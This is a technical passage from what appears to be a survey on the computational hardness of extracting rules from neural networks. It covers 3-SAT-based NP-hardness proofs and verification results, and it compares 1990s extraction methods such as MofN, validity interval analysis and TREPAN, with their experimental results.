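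The phrase "in many cases" does not specify which networks and rule language the hardness theorem covers, or whether it concerns the shortest rule set or any exact one. These details matter because a theorem about shortest rule sets would still allow a fast algorithm that finds somewhat longer ones, and a theorem about networks with hidden layers would not apply to a single threshold unit. Citing Golea for the general claim that "rule extraction is NP-hard" is therefore less informative than it seems. The 3-SAT construction settles these points for one case: networks with a single hidden layer, conjunctive rules for output 1, and any exact list.

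Theory came late to rule extraction. The conference paper *The truth is in there* (Tickle, Golea and colleagues, 1997) still counted identifying the factors that limit rule extraction among the key challenges. *The truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998), which Golea also co-wrote, called for a consistent theoretical basis for what had until recently been "a disparate collection of empirical results". By then researchers had been publishing extraction methods for ten years. Saito and Nakano, Fu, and Towell and Shavlik had limited their searches well before 1996, so they must have been reacting to the exponential searches themselves rather than to Golea's theorem.

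Someone who wants readable rules for a medical diagnosis can train a network on patient records and extract rules from it, or apply a rule learner or decision-tree program directly to the records. If both tasks are NP-hard, NP-hardness is no reason to prefer one over the other, so it doesn't explain a shift from networks to decision trees.

But the comparison does not make the two tasks equally difficult in practice. NP-hardness is a lower bound on worst-case difficulty, and two NP-hard problems can differ greatly in difficulty on the instances people actually meet. Zhou also distinguishes two purposes of extraction, which the comparison affects differently. Extraction *using* neural networks aims to produce accurate, readable rules, and the user could replace the network with another tool. Extraction *for* neural networks aims to show how a particular network works. This second purpose requires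 extracting rules from the network itself, because rules learned directly from patient records describe the patients and may be wrong about the network.

### Where the hardness begins

The one-sum check that works for a single threshold unit fails in the three-clause network, because making x1 true helps switch h1 on but also helps switch h2 off. It is easy to find an input that switches on either unit, but hard to find one that switches on all the hidden units together.

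Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, worked out how much harder hidden layers make several such questions. They compared single threshold units (perceptrons), networks with hidden layers of ReLU units, and free binary decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees. A ReLU unit outputs its net input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. All the models take true-or-false inputs and give a true-or-false answer.

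| Question | Decision diagrams | One threshold unit | Networks with hidden layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does this conjunctive rule hold? | polynomial time | polynomial time | co-NP-complete |
| Can changing at most k features of this case change the output? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Does a valid rule with at most k conditions cover this case? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
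| How many inputs that match these conditions give output 1? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The class Σ₂ᵖ in the third row contains the problems that would be in NP if answers to NP questions were available in a single step. The shortest-rule question fits this definition because one must find k conditions and then check that every input meeting them gives the same output. Most complexity theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ is larger than NP. If so, finding the shortest rule for a case is harder than checking a proposed rule. #P is the counting version of NP and includes problems such as counting the assignments that satisfy a formula.

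For a single unit, the shortest rule is easy to find. Barceló and colleagues rank the features of the case by how much their present values support the output, then test whether fixing the top k is enough to guarantee that output. For example, the unit from Craven's thesis has weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and bias −9. In a case where x1, x2 and x3 are true and the others are false, the five features contribute 6, 4, 4, 0 and 4. The false x5 contributes 4 because it keeps its weight of −4 out of the sum. With only x1 fixed, the total can fall to 6 − 4 − 9 = −7. With x1 and x2 fixed, it can fall to −3. With x1, x2 and x3 fixed, it is at least 1, so the shortest rule for this case has three conditions.

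Finding a maximally general rule, which need not be the shortest, takes less work. One starts with all n features of the case as conditions and tries dropping each in turn, putting it back if the rule becomes invalid, which takes n checks. With a single unit, each check is one sum, so the whole procedure is fast, but with a hidden layer each check is an instance of a co-NP-complete problem.

The last row of the table shows a question that is hard even for a single unit, but only when the weights are very large. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can go through the inputs one by one and tally the number of ways to reach each possible total. Barceló and colleagues proved that for networks with hidden layers, counting remains #P-complete even if all the weights are small.

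How many hidden units does it take before checking a rule becomes hard? With large weights and true-or-false inputs, two are enough. Suppose the inputs stand for the numbers 5, 9, 14 and 20, and one hidden unit switches on when the chosen numbers add up to at least 25, the other when they add up to at most 25:

- first hidden unit: 5·x1 + 9·x2 + 14·x3 + 20·x4 − 24.5
- second hidden unit: −5·x1 − 9·x2 − 14·x3 − 20·x4 + 25.5

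The output unit is on only when the selected numbers add up to exactly 25, as 5 and 20 do here. The rule "always 0" would hold if no selection added up to 25. Deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a target is the subset-sum problem, another standard NP-complete problem.

Keeping a tally of totals again works if the numbers are small. In the example no total exceeds 48, so a program has at most 49 totals to track, however it combines the inputs. With more hidden units, it would have to record combinations of totals, with one total per unit. If each unit can have 1,000 different totals, two units allow a million combinations and ten allow 10³⁰. This growth makes the 3-SAT networks hard, because they have one hidden unit for every clause, even though their link weights are all −1, 0 or 1.

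All the hardness results for networks in the table already hold for a small, fixed number of layers, so the usual complexity classes do not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore used a finer classification, which treats k, the number of features one may change, as a small quantity separate from the size of the network. For networks whose weights have few digits, they proved that the second question in the table is strictly harder with 36 layers than with 6, assuming that the classes in this finer hierarchy are distinct. The networks of the 1990s usually had one or two hidden layers, which was already enough for the main hardness results to apply.

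### A verification proof and its repair

Engineers who want guarantees about modern networks face an equivalent problem, which Sälzer and Lange study under the name reachability. The problem is to decide whether some input that satisfies one given condition makes the network produce an output that satisfies another. A rule "if A then B" is true exactly when no input that satisfies A produces an output that violates B, so checking the rule means solving a reachability problem and reversing the answer.

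Katz and colleagues had published a proof that reachability is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Sälzer and Lange saw no reason to doubt the result but found mistakes in both halves of the proof. One half has to show that the problem is NP-hard, again by translating 3-SAT. The difficulty is that a variable in 3-SAT is true or false, while a ReLU network accepts any number. The network therefore needs a component that detects inputs other than 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues used

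ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1)

for a small constant ε, and claimed that, for x between 0 and 1, the value lies between 0 and ε only if x is close to 0 or 1. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, however, both terms are 0 and the input passes. This is enough to wreck the translation. If every variable is 0.5, so is every literal, each clause adds up to 1.5, and the network treats it as satisfied. Every 3-SAT formula would appear to have a solution, including the one with eight clauses that has none.

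Sälzer and Lange replaced the component with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which equals 0 only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues had meanwhile repaired this half of the proof differently in a longer version of their article.

The other half must show that the problem is in NP, meaning that every "yes" answer has a short proof. Katz and colleagues used the input itself as the proof, but inputs are real numbers, and they had not shown that a suitable one could be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead proposed a list of which ReLU units are active. Once that list is fixed, every unit computes a linear function, and the remaining question is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

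The repair also showed that it is feasible to check a small network exactly if its inputs can take any value in a range, as blood pressure can. An algorithm can try every pattern of active and inactive units and solve one linear program for each. A network with ten ReLU units has at most 1,024 patterns, however many inputs it has, but with fifty units there are up to about 10¹⁵. Sälzer and Lange conclude that the hardness comes from the number of nonlinear units. The result does not carry over to true-or-false inputs, where checking the subset-sum network is hard with only two hidden units.

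The problem stays NP-hard when the network is simplified in other ways, such as limiting it to one hidden layer and a single output. It also stays NP-hard if no unit has more than two incoming links with non-zero weights, so removing links does not eliminate the worst cases. The same is true if every weight and bias is one of three values (one negative, one positive and zero).

### Checking richer rules and whole rule sets

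A more expressive rule language can make a description far shorter, as M-of-N rules do for units that count. Wurm shows that, for ReLU networks, checking rules in the more expressive languages stays in the same complexity class as checking simpler rules. The simplest rules in this analysis restrict single features to intervals, for example "x1 lies between 1 and 2". Oblique rules allow conditions that combine features, such as "x1 + 2·x2 is at most 3", and M-of-N rules count how many such conditions hold. Each language contains the one before, since an oblique condition is a 1-of-1 rule. Wurm therefore only had to prove that the simplest kind is hard to check and that the richest kind is in co-NP.

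Checking monotonicity rules is also co-NP-complete. Some extraction methods produce fuzzy rules such as "if x1 is big and x2 is small, the output is big", which are too vague to be true or false. Wurm interprets them as monotonicity rules, for example that raising x1 and lowering x2 never lowers the output. To check such a rule, one can combine two copies of the network, give each copy one of the two inputs being compared, and check a single oblique rule for the combined network.

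For networks of threshold units, Wurm's proof for ordinary rules uses the 3-SAT formula as the "if" part of the rule and a contradiction as the "then" part. The rule therefore holds exactly when the formula has no solution, whatever the network computes. The hardness comes entirely from allowing complicated conditions in the rule, so a reader who wants short conjunctive rules could ignore this proof. The construction with the rule "always 0" does matter to such a reader, because the rule is trivial and all the difficulty comes from the network. Wurm's proof for ReLU networks has this form.

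A user given a list of rules may want to know whether the rules contradict each other and whether they settle every case. Wurm calls a set of rules consistent if some network could satisfy all of them, and exhaustive if they allow at most one output for every input. Deciding either property is co-NP-hard for interval rules, oblique rules and M-of-N rules.

With plain conjunctive rules, only the coverage question is difficult. Conflicts are easy to check because two rules with different conclusions clash unless some feature appears in one and its negation in the other, and a list of 100 rules has only 4,950 pairs to compare. The three rules for output 0 in the example above cover every input exactly when the original three-clause formula has no solution. The same holds for any 3-SAT formula, so deciding whether a list of conjunctive rules covers all cases is co-NP-complete even when no network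 is involved.

Wurm also proves a result that does not depend on computing time. If a finite, consistent set of interval, oblique and M-of-N rules is exhaustive for a ReLU network, the network computes a constant function. The proof starts with a small region where the output varies and each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere. Shifting the inputs slightly inside that region gives a new network that produces only outputs the old one already produced there. The new network therefore satisfies every rule the old one did, so the rules do not determine the output.

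The theorem concerns exact numerical outputs, which a rule such as "the output lies between 1 and 2" does not determine. It does not prevent a finite set of rules from describing the predicted class exactly. A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, which oblique rules can describe, though there may be far too many rules to read.

### From worst cases to trained networks

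The proofs use networks whose weights encode 3-SAT formulas, but trained networks are not built this way. Using the theorems to explain why extraction fails in practice requires assuming that trained networks are similar enough to these hard cases, and that users needed the exact answers to which the theorems apply.

The first assumption applies only above a certain size. Brute force may be enough for a small network. With twenty true-or-false inputs, a computer that tries a thousand combinations a second finishes in under 18 minutes. The promoter problem, however, has about 2 × 10³⁴ possible DNA sequences, so an exact check has to exploit the network's structure, and the worst-case theorems become relevant.

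The strongest reason for caution is that training a neural network is also NP-complete. Lin and Vitter proved this in *Complexity Results on Learning by Neural Nets* for a network with only two non-input units, one of them hidden. Researchers still trained much larger networks, and every network from which anyone has extracted rules was trained successfully even though training is hard in the worst case. NP-hardness alone therefore cannot explain why extraction failed.

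The success of training is a good reason to expect approximate extraction to work, but a much weaker reason to expect exact extraction to work. The training theorem concerns finding weights that fit all the examples. In practice, people who train networks accept weights that misclassify a few, whereas exact extraction allows no errors.

In verification, however, the difficulty does appear in networks that people want to check. Sälzer and Lange write that all known algorithms for exact reachability scale poorly to networks of the size used in real applications, which they find unsurprising for an NP-complete problem. But these networks are far larger than those of the 1990s, so we cannot infer from them how often an exact method would have failed on a network with a dozen hidden units.

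Researchers could also avoid the hard cases by restricting the network's design. Holena, in *Extraction of Fuzzy Logic Rules from Data*, points out that all the methods for extracting fuzzy rules relied on specialised networks built for extraction. An NP-hardness proof for arbitrary networks does not automatically apply to such designs. However, these methods cannot explain a network that someone else has already trained in the ordinary way.

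A model can also be readable even if some question about it is NP-hard. Barceló and colleagues show that finding the shortest rule for a case is NP-complete even for decision trees, the standard example of a readable model, but easy for a threshold unit. The counting question is instead harder for the threshold unit than for decision trees. They do not claim that their measure of interpretability is definitive, and they list its focus on worst cases and on explanations of single decisions as limitations.

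The second assumption, that users needed exact answers, is more doubtful. If a network with thirty true-or-false inputs outputs 1 for only one input combination, the rule "always 0" is wrong, and the 3-SAT proof depends on distinguishing such a network from one that always outputs 0. Yet the rule has nearly perfect fidelity, because it agrees with the network on all but one of about a billion input combinations.

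Barceló and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can even approximate the number of inputs for which a network with hidden layers outputs 1, to within a chosen percentage of the true number. Such an algorithm does exist for single threshold units. The problem is harder with hidden layers because these networks can encode 3-SAT formulas. Any percentage of zero is zero, so the algorithm would have to return exactly zero when the formula has no solution and a positive number otherwise, which would solve 3-SAT.

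Estimating fidelity does not require that kind of precision. For a network of any size, a random sample of 1,000 inputs is enough to estimate the share on which the rules and the network agree, with an error of no more than about three percentage points 95% of the time. The hardness of approximate counting matters when the interesting output is rare. If a network raises an alarm for one input in a million, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain no alarms, and the rule "never an alarm" will appear perfect.

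Even this theorem is about counting inputs rather than finding rules. Neither it nor the proofs about exact rules show that it is hard to find a short rule set that agrees with a trained network on, say, 95 per cent of the cases its users will meet.

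## Faster methods of the 1990s and what each gave up

By 1996, researchers had several ways to extract rules without an exponential search. But the 3-SAT construction implies that no method can be both fast and exact on every network unless P equals NP. Each fast method therefore had to restrict the networks it handled or produce rules whose outputs sometimes differed from the network's, and most did both.

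### Grouping similar weights

Towell and Shavlik proposed the MofN algorithm as a replacement for the subset method. It treats links with similar weights as interchangeable. If three links into a unit all have weights of about 6, it matters how many of them are active, but not which ones. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Cluster the links into each hidden and output unit. Every link starts as a group of its own, and the program keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are less than 0.25 apart.
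2. Average the weights within each group.
3. Eliminate groups that don't matter. The program first removes any group that can never change whether the unit switches on. It then runs the training examples through the network, cancelling one group at a time, and removes groups whose absence makes no difference for any example.
4. Optimise the biases by retraining them with backpropagation while the weights stay fixed. A steeper transfer function makes the units behave more like switches.
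5. Extract a weighted rule for each unit by copying out its new bias and remaining weights.
6. Simplify the weighted rules into M-of-N rules where possible.

In their example, a unit has seven links, and clustering leaves three with weight 6.1 and four with weight 1.1. The four weak links add at most 4.4, so the total is at most 10.5 with one strong link active and at least 12.2 with two. If the unit's threshold lies between these values, the weak links never affect whether the unit activates, and the rule becomes "at least 2 of the 3 strong links are active".

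Grouping shrinks the search because the program only has to count the active links in each group. The seven links have 128 subsets, but only 4 × 5 = 20 combinations of counts. If a unit's 228 links fell into three groups of 76, there would be 77³ combinations, or about 457,000, compared with 4 × 10⁶⁸ subsets. But if no two weights are similar, every link forms its own group and the search doesn't shrink.

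Towell and Shavlik describe the running time as "approximately cubic" in the number of links per unit. For u units with l links each and n training examples, they estimate u·l² steps for clustering, n·u·l for elimination and u·l for each other step except retraining the biases. They could not analyse the retraining precisely, but in a note they cite Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that backpropagation usually takes about (u·l)³ steps in practice. This is the only cubic term in their analysis, so the cubic figure is a rule of thumb, not a proven bound. Their estimate for elimination also ignores the number of possible totals, although they call the first part of that step very similar to the subset method. The estimate can hold only when there are few groups.

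The algorithm loses exactness before it produces any rules. Averaging changes the weights, retraining changes the biases, and a group removed because it had no effect on the training examples may affect the output for other inputs. The weighted rules in step 5 exactly describe the altered network rather than the original.

MofN also depends on weights that form clusters, and Towell and Shavlik listed its need for networks built from hand-written rules as a limitation. Craven reports that Towell had not obtained small, accurate rule sets from ordinary networks. Craven therefore trained ordinary networks with soft weight-sharing, Nowlan and Hinton's technique that penalises weights far from a few cluster centres and learns the positions of those centres. MofN then worked on both of his test problems. But when he left out the penalty, the rules were about as accurate, and they were longer for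 only one of the problems. MofN may need clustered weights less than Towell and Shavlik thought, although two problems are weak evidence.

### Matching weights to templates

Alexander and Mozer avoided the search by working out in advance what the weights for each M-of-N rule should look like. They called such an ideal pattern a weight template. Inputs take the values −1 and 1. Each of the N conditions in the rule gets the weight p, or −p if the condition is negated, and all other inputs get 0. The bias is (1 + N − 2M)·p. If j of the N conditions hold, the total is

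(2j − N)·p + (1 + N − 2M)·p = (2(j − M) + 1)·p

which is positive exactly when j is at least M.

The program generates a set of templates and, for each one, chooses the p that brings it closest to the unit's actual weights. It then returns the rule whose template is closest. A unit with k inputs needs roughly k²/4 templates, because only the N largest weights matter for each N and the sign of the unit's bias rules out about half the values of M.

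One of their tests was to predict the party of a member of the US Congress from 16 votes. A unit with 16 inputs has about 459 million possible M-of-N rules, but only 72 templates to compare. The rule they extracted most often had the form "at least 5 of these 6, or this one", where the last condition concerned a vote on freezing physicians' fees. This is a nested rule, meaning that an M-of-N condition is part of an "or" or an "and". Including nested rules raises the number of templates to the order of k³, or 1,250 for 20 inputs.

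The shortcut depends on coding false as −1 and true as 1. If false is 0 instead, the template's bias also depends on how many conditions the rule negates, and the program has to generate many more templates.

The nearest template need not be the most faithful one. With inputs of −1 and 1, the five-input unit from Craven's thesis has weights 3, 2, 2, 0 and −2 and a bias of −4. There are nine simple templates to compare, and the two nearest are almost tied:

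| Rule: output 1 if | Squared distance from the unit's weights | Inputs misclassified (of 32) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x1 and x2 and x3 and not x5 | 3.08 | 6 |
| at least 3 of {x1, x2, x3, not x5} | 3.20 | 2 |
| x1 and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5} | 0.64 | 0 |

A program limited to simple M-of-N rules would choose the first, although the second makes a third as many errors. The last rule is exact, but it is nested. (Its distance assumes a template with weights 2p, p, p, 0 and −p and bias −2p.)

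Alexander and Mozer suggested checking the match by dividing the squared distance by the sum of the squared weights, including the bias. Here that gives about 8 per cent for the first rule, while the units in their simple logic problems averaged at most 2.2 per cent, so a user would have at least some warning of a poor match.

They expected Towell and Shavlik's method to be more accurate but to need much more computing and to rely on training examples. Templates suited people who wanted the nearest symbolic interpretation of a unit rather than a precise description. Like MofN, the template method assumes that hidden units are nearly always fully on or fully off. Craven adds that it works only with discrete features and assumes that individual hidden units stand for something meaningful.

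### Simplifying the network first

A method that retrains the network can also shrink it before extracting rules. Craven describes one such method, which Setiono and Liu published in 1995. It first prunes the network by repeatedly removing links, while a penalty during training pushes the remaining weights towards zero. It then runs the training examples through the network, groups each hidden unit's activation values, and restricts the unit to a few discrete levels. After retraining the network to compensate, it extracts rules for each hidden and output unit, using the training examples as seeds for the search.

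Each of these steps can save a great deal of work. Pruning a hidden unit from twenty links to five reduces the number of subsets from about a million to 32. Three hidden units with three levels each have only 27 joint states, so the search for rules about the output unit is short. Using several levels also relaxes the assumption that hidden units are either on or off. Training examples guide the search, so it can skip combinations that never occur in the data.

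These steps do not guarantee speed, because if the network needs most of its links to classify well, pruning will leave most of them in place and the search will stay large. Craven notes that Setiono and Liu demonstrated concise rule sets for networks with few hidden units, and that the seeded search may miss some of a unit's rules. He considers the method's main weakness to be how much it assumes about the network and its training. The rules describe the pruned and retrained network, which may classify some cases differently from the original.

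### Testing rules with intervals

Thrun wanted to extract rules from ordinary networks as they were, without special training and without assuming that hidden units are switches. His method, validity interval analysis, tests a proposed rule by trying to derive a contradiction from the assumption that the rule is false:

1. Give every unit an interval of possible activations. The rule's conditions set the intervals for the inputs. The output gets the values that would contradict the rule, and hidden units start with their full range.
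2. Work forwards through the layers. For each unit, calculate the lowest and highest net input that the previous layer's intervals allow, and narrow the unit's own interval accordingly.
3. Work backwards, narrowing the intervals of earlier layers to values that are compatible with later ones.
4. Repeat. If an interval becomes empty, no input can satisfy the conditions and still produce the wrong output, so the rule is valid. If the intervals stop narrowing first, the rule remains unconfirmed.

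Finding the lowest or highest value at each step is a linear programming problem, because once the intervals are fixed, the limits on a layer's activations are all linear.

For example, suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden logistic units. The first unit has the net input 10x − 5 and the second 5 − 10x, so their activations always add up to 1. The output unit is on only if they add up to more than 1.5, so the rule "the output is always off" is valid. To test the rule, the program assumes that the output is on. Neither activation can exceed 1, so both must be above 0.5. The first is above 0.5 only if x is above 0.5, and the second only if x is below 0.5, which is a contradiction.

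Gallant's earlier interval test worked only forwards from the inputs. In this example, it would allow each hidden unit almost any value between 0 and 1. Their sum could then reach nearly 2, so the test would fail to confirm the rule. Craven credits Thrun's backward step with confirming valid rules that Gallant's test could not.

The improved test can also fail. Suppose the network has a second input with two such hidden units of its own, and the output unit is on only if the four activations add up to more than 2.5. They always add up to 2, so "always off" is still valid. But the intervals don't record that the two units in a pair move in opposite directions. They allow one activation to be near 0 while the other three are near 1, for a total of almost 3, so no interval narrows and the test can't confirm the rule.

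Thrun recognised this problem and attributed it to analysing each layer of weights separately. A better test could confirm more rules. But checking a rule is co-NP-complete, so unless P equals NP, any polynomial-time test that never accepts an invalid rule must fail to confirm some valid ones.

The test also needs candidate rules, and Thrun describes two ways to generate them. The first starts with very general rules, such as "everything belongs to this class", and replaces each unconfirmed rule with narrower ones that together cover the same cases. With discrete inputs, this is a breadth-first search through the possible rules, so it grows exponentially, as earlier searches did.

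The other way starts with a single case and widens its intervals as long as the test confirms the result. Thrun applied this to a network that predicted the position of a robot arm that could hit the table it stood on. Starting from one safe setting of the five joints, the program found that the arm was safe whenever the second joint angle was at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°. It had removed eight of the ten original bounds, and the rule covered 17.1 per cent of all joint settings. Rules near the boundary between safe and unsafe settings were much narrower, and even 10,000 rules covered only 84.4 per cent of the settings.

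Thrun listed speed among the method's limitations, because each test requires solving many linear programs and the search may require many tests. But in his experiments, the intervals settled reasonably quickly.

### From searching to learning

Craven and Shavlik treated rule extraction as a learning problem in which the network labels the examples. Because the network can classify any number of new cases, the learning program is not limited to a fixed number of examples, as it would be if it learned from patient records.

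Their 1994 method, which Craven describes as a precursor of TREPAN, learned if-then rules from subset queries. In a subset query, the learner specifies a region, such as all cases where x1 and x2 are true, and finds out whether the network assigns every case in it to the same class. Starting from one case with n conditions, a learner can try dropping each condition in turn and reach a maximally general rule after only n queries.

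However, answering a subset query is the same task as checking a rule, so it is hard for networks with hidden layers. Craven pointed out that validity interval analysis could answer the queries, but might confirm only overly specific rules. Even if every query were answered correctly, the number of rules needed to cover every case could be exponential.

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, uses membership queries. Each query runs the network once to get the predicted class of a single case. Since TREPAN needs nothing else from the network, it can work with almost any classifier.

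Craven also replaced rules with a decision tree. As a list of rules grows, it becomes harder to find the cases that no rule covers yet. A decision tree always gives a prediction for every case, so the program can start with a very simple tree and refine it where it disagrees with the network:

1. Label the training examples with the network's predictions and start with a tree that is a single leaf.
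2. For each new leaf, generate extra cases that would reach it until the sample is large enough, and label them with the network. Craven and Shavlik used at least 1,000 cases for each test in their 1996 experiments.
3. Choose the leaf where refinement could add the most fidelity.
4. Find the single-feature test that best separates the classes in that leaf's sample, and try to improve it by adding conditions to form an M-of-N test.
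5. Split the leaf with this test and return to step 2. Stop when the tree reaches its size limit or every leaf appears to contain only one class.

TREPAN chooses which leaf to split next by multiplying the share of cases that reach each leaf by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree. A leaf that receives 40 per cent of cases and matches the network on 95 per cent of them scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A leaf that receives 10 per cent and matches on 70 per cent scores 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so TREPAN would split it first. Because of this best-first growth, the user can stop at any tree size and the splits already made will have targeted the largest known disagreements.

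The program builds an M-of-N test by adding one condition at a time. It can turn "2 of {x1, x2}" into "2 of {x1, x2, x3}" or "3 of {x1, x2, x3}". It keeps the two best tests at each stage and rejects changes that don't divide the sample in a significantly different way.

Generating cases for a leaf could be NP-hard. A 3-SAT clause such as (x1 or x2 or x3) is a 1-of-3 test, so a path through many tests that share features could encode a 3-SAT formula, and finding a case that reaches the end of the path would mean solving the formula. TREPAN avoids this by never using the same feature in two M-of-N tests on one path. This rules out some short descriptions. For example, TREPAN cannot express "at least 2 but not at least 3 of these six" as two successive M-of-N tests, because both would use the same six features.

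The generated cases may also be unrealistic, because TREPAN models each feature's distribution separately and captures only some of the dependencies between features. Craven obtained more faithful trees without the generated cases when the task was to diagnose faults on telephone lines.

### What TREPAN's running time covers

Craven calculated the cost of adding one test to the tree. Let m be the number of cases in the sample, n the number of features and v the largest number of values a discrete feature can take. Evaluating one M-of-N test on the sample takes up to about m·n·v steps. Each round of the search tries up to about m·n changes, because a numerical feature can offer almost as many thresholds as there are cases. There can be up to n·v rounds. Multiplying these three gives

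O(m² · n³ · v²)

Doubling the number of features therefore multiplies the bound by eight but squares the number of conjunctive rules. If TREPAN uses only single-feature tests, the bound falls to O(d·m²·n) for a leaf at depth d. Both bounds treat the time to classify one case as constant.

They apply to one node, and Craven treats the number of nodes as a constant because the user sets it. They therefore don't show how many nodes the tree needs to reach a given fidelity. With single-feature tests, an exact tree for parity on twenty inputs has over a million leaves. The 1996 experiments limited trees to 15 tests, which allows 16 leaves.

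Craven looked for a bound on fidelity in learning theory and didn't find a satisfactory one. He cited an algorithm by Bshouty that can learn any decision tree over true-or-false features, but its running time depends on the size of the smallest tree that matches the network exactly, which may be enormous. An algorithm by Auer and colleagues comes close to the best tree of a fixed depth, whatever the network computes. Its running time grows exponentially with the depth, so Craven considered it practical only for shallow trees.

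### Generality against speed

Craven reviewed the methods that preceded TREPAN and noticed that the most general ones scaled worst. He gave validity interval analysis as an example of a general method and template matching as an example of a scalable one.

| Method | Networks it handles | How the work grows | Relation of the rules to the original network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MofN | units act as switches, weights form clusters | roughly cubic in links per unit | approximate |
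| Weight templates | units act as switches, discrete features | k² or k³ templates per unit | approximate |
| Pruning and discretising | networks the user can retrain | depends on the links that remain | approximate |
| Validity intervals | any continuous, monotonic transfer function | many linear programs per rule, plus a search for rules | every confirmed rule is valid |
| TREPAN | any classifier with discrete classes | polynomial for each node | approximate |

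Some specialised networks need no search. Craven describes a training method by Blasig that pushes every weight towards −6, 0 or 6 and every bias towards an odd multiple of 3. A unit with positive weights of 6 and a bias of −9 switches on when at least two of its inputs are on, so one can read the rule from the numbers. In another family of networks, each hidden unit responds to only one small region of the input space and translates directly into a conjunctive rule.

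Craven objected that designing networks for easy rule extraction avoids the problem instead of solving it. Such networks learn differently from ordinary ones and may predict less well.

TREPAN broke this pattern by handling more kinds of classifier than validity interval analysis while taking only polynomial time per node. It did this by approximating the network, as Craven acknowledged, because he assumed that many networks have no short description with perfect fidelity. MofN and weight templates were already inexact and were not general, so TREPAN gained generality without losing anything those methods still had.

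TREPAN gave up the guarantee that validity interval analysis provides. When Thrun's test confirms that a range of joint angles is safe, the network predicts "safe" for every setting in that range. A TREPAN leaf labelled "safe" means only that the network predicted "safe" for most or all of a sample, which can easily miss rare collisions. This is a serious problem for someone who has to rule out a collision, though it matters little to someone who wants to know broadly what a network has learned.

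## How large the extracted rule sets were in experiments

Majority and parity show how long a list of conjunctive rules can become for networks built as hard cases. Experiments are needed to show how long the lists are for networks trained on data. Much of the evidence from the 1990s comes from one group at the University of Wisconsin, which included Towell, Shavlik and Craven.

### Two problems from molecular biology

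Towell and Shavlik compared SUBSET, their version of the subset method, with MofN, which they proposed as its replacement. One test was the promoter problem, with 53 promoters and 53 other stretches of DNA. The other was to find splice junctions, the points where the cells of higher organisms cut out superfluous DNA when making a protein. The network had to decide whether the centre of a 60-letter sequence marked the start of a superfluous stretch, the end of one, or neither. They used a random 1,000 of the 3,190 splice-junction examples because of "processing constraints".

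The networks for both problems started from hand-written rules taken from the biological literature. Before training, these rules classified only half of the promoter examples correctly, because they recognised none of the promoters. They classified 61 per cent of the splice-junction examples correctly.

Towell and Shavlik used tenfold cross-validation. They split the examples into ten parts, trained a network on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served as the test set. They ran the whole procedure ten times, so each average covers 100 trained networks.

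| Problem and method | Rules | Conditions | Agreement with the network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promoters, SUBSET | 322 | 1,582 | 87% |
| Promoters, MofN | fewer than 14 | about 80 | 99% |
| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 364 | 1,072 | 86% |
| Splice junctions, MofN | fewer than 21 | similar to the hand-written rules | 93% |

The entries for MofN's size are rough because Towell and Shavlik only plotted them in a chart. They write that MofN's sets had fewer rules than the hand-written sets and about as many conditions. The hand-written set for promoters has 14 rules with about 80 conditions, counting each DNA letter as one condition, and the one for splice junctions has 21 rules. They give SUBSET's agreement on splice junctions as 86 per cent in their table but 87 per cent in the text.

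SUBSET produced about three rules for every example in the promoter data. MofN described the same networks with a small fraction of the rules, and its rules agreed with the networks more often. Much of the length of SUBSET's lists for these networks therefore came from its rule language.

The agreement figures come from training examples, which are an easier test than unseen examples. They also combine cases where the network was right with cases where it was wrong, and the rules matched the network much less often when it was wrong. When the promoter networks classified an example correctly, MofN's rules gave the same answer 98 per cent of the time. When the networks made a mistake, MofN's rules repeated it only 10 per cent of the time, and SUBSET's rules 24 per cent. At least one of the MofN figures must be slightly off, because an average of 98 and 10 can't reach the overall agreement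 of 99 per cent. On splice junctions, MofN's rules repeated 31 per cent of the networks' mistakes and SUBSET's repeated 38 per cent.

Most of the network's mistakes are missing from both sets of rules, so someone who wants to know where the network goes wrong would learn little from them. This matters less to someone who only wants a good classifier. On new examples, the accuracy of MofN's rules did not differ significantly from that of the networks on either problem, and on splice junctions it was slightly higher. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to overfitting: the networks had learned accidental patterns in the training data, and extraction removed some of them. SUBSET's rules were significantly less accurate than MofN's on both problems.

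### Why SUBSET's counts are not the length of an exact description

The counts of 322 and 364 rules reflect limits that Towell and Shavlik set on SUBSET's search to get about 300 rules per problem. An exact list from SUBSET would have been longer, but these counts don't show how much longer.

They also printed a smaller set of rules. To get it, they trained one promoter network on all 106 sequences and tightened the limits until the rules would fit on a page. The resulting 36 rules misclassified about 25 per cent of the training examples, while the sets of about 320 rules disagreed with their networks on 13 per cent. Misclassification and disagreement with the network are different measures, but they should be close, because the other figures imply that the networks were right on roughly 95 per cent of the training examples. On this rough comparison, nine times as many rules cut the error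 rate by about half.

MofN's set for the same network has nine rules, five of which are still weighted sums. Another requires at least three of five DNA letters, which is equivalent to ten conjunctive rules. Towell and Shavlik also counted MofN's rules before the final simplification step, which can replace one weighted rule with as many as five simpler ones. The comparison in the table therefore favors MofN somewhat, but far too little to explain a gap of more than 300 rules.

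The MONK's problems have only 432 cases altogether, so the rules could be checked against every input, which was impossible on the DNA problems. Towell and Shavlik gave the networks deliberately faulty starting rules and enlarged the training set until the network, MofN's rules and SUBSET's rules all classified every case correctly, or until no cases were left to add. For the first problem, MofN recovered the original rules from four of the five faulty versions. For the second, it found the correct rules whenever it learned the problem. MofN could therefore produce exact descriptions of small networks whose behaviour suited its rule language.

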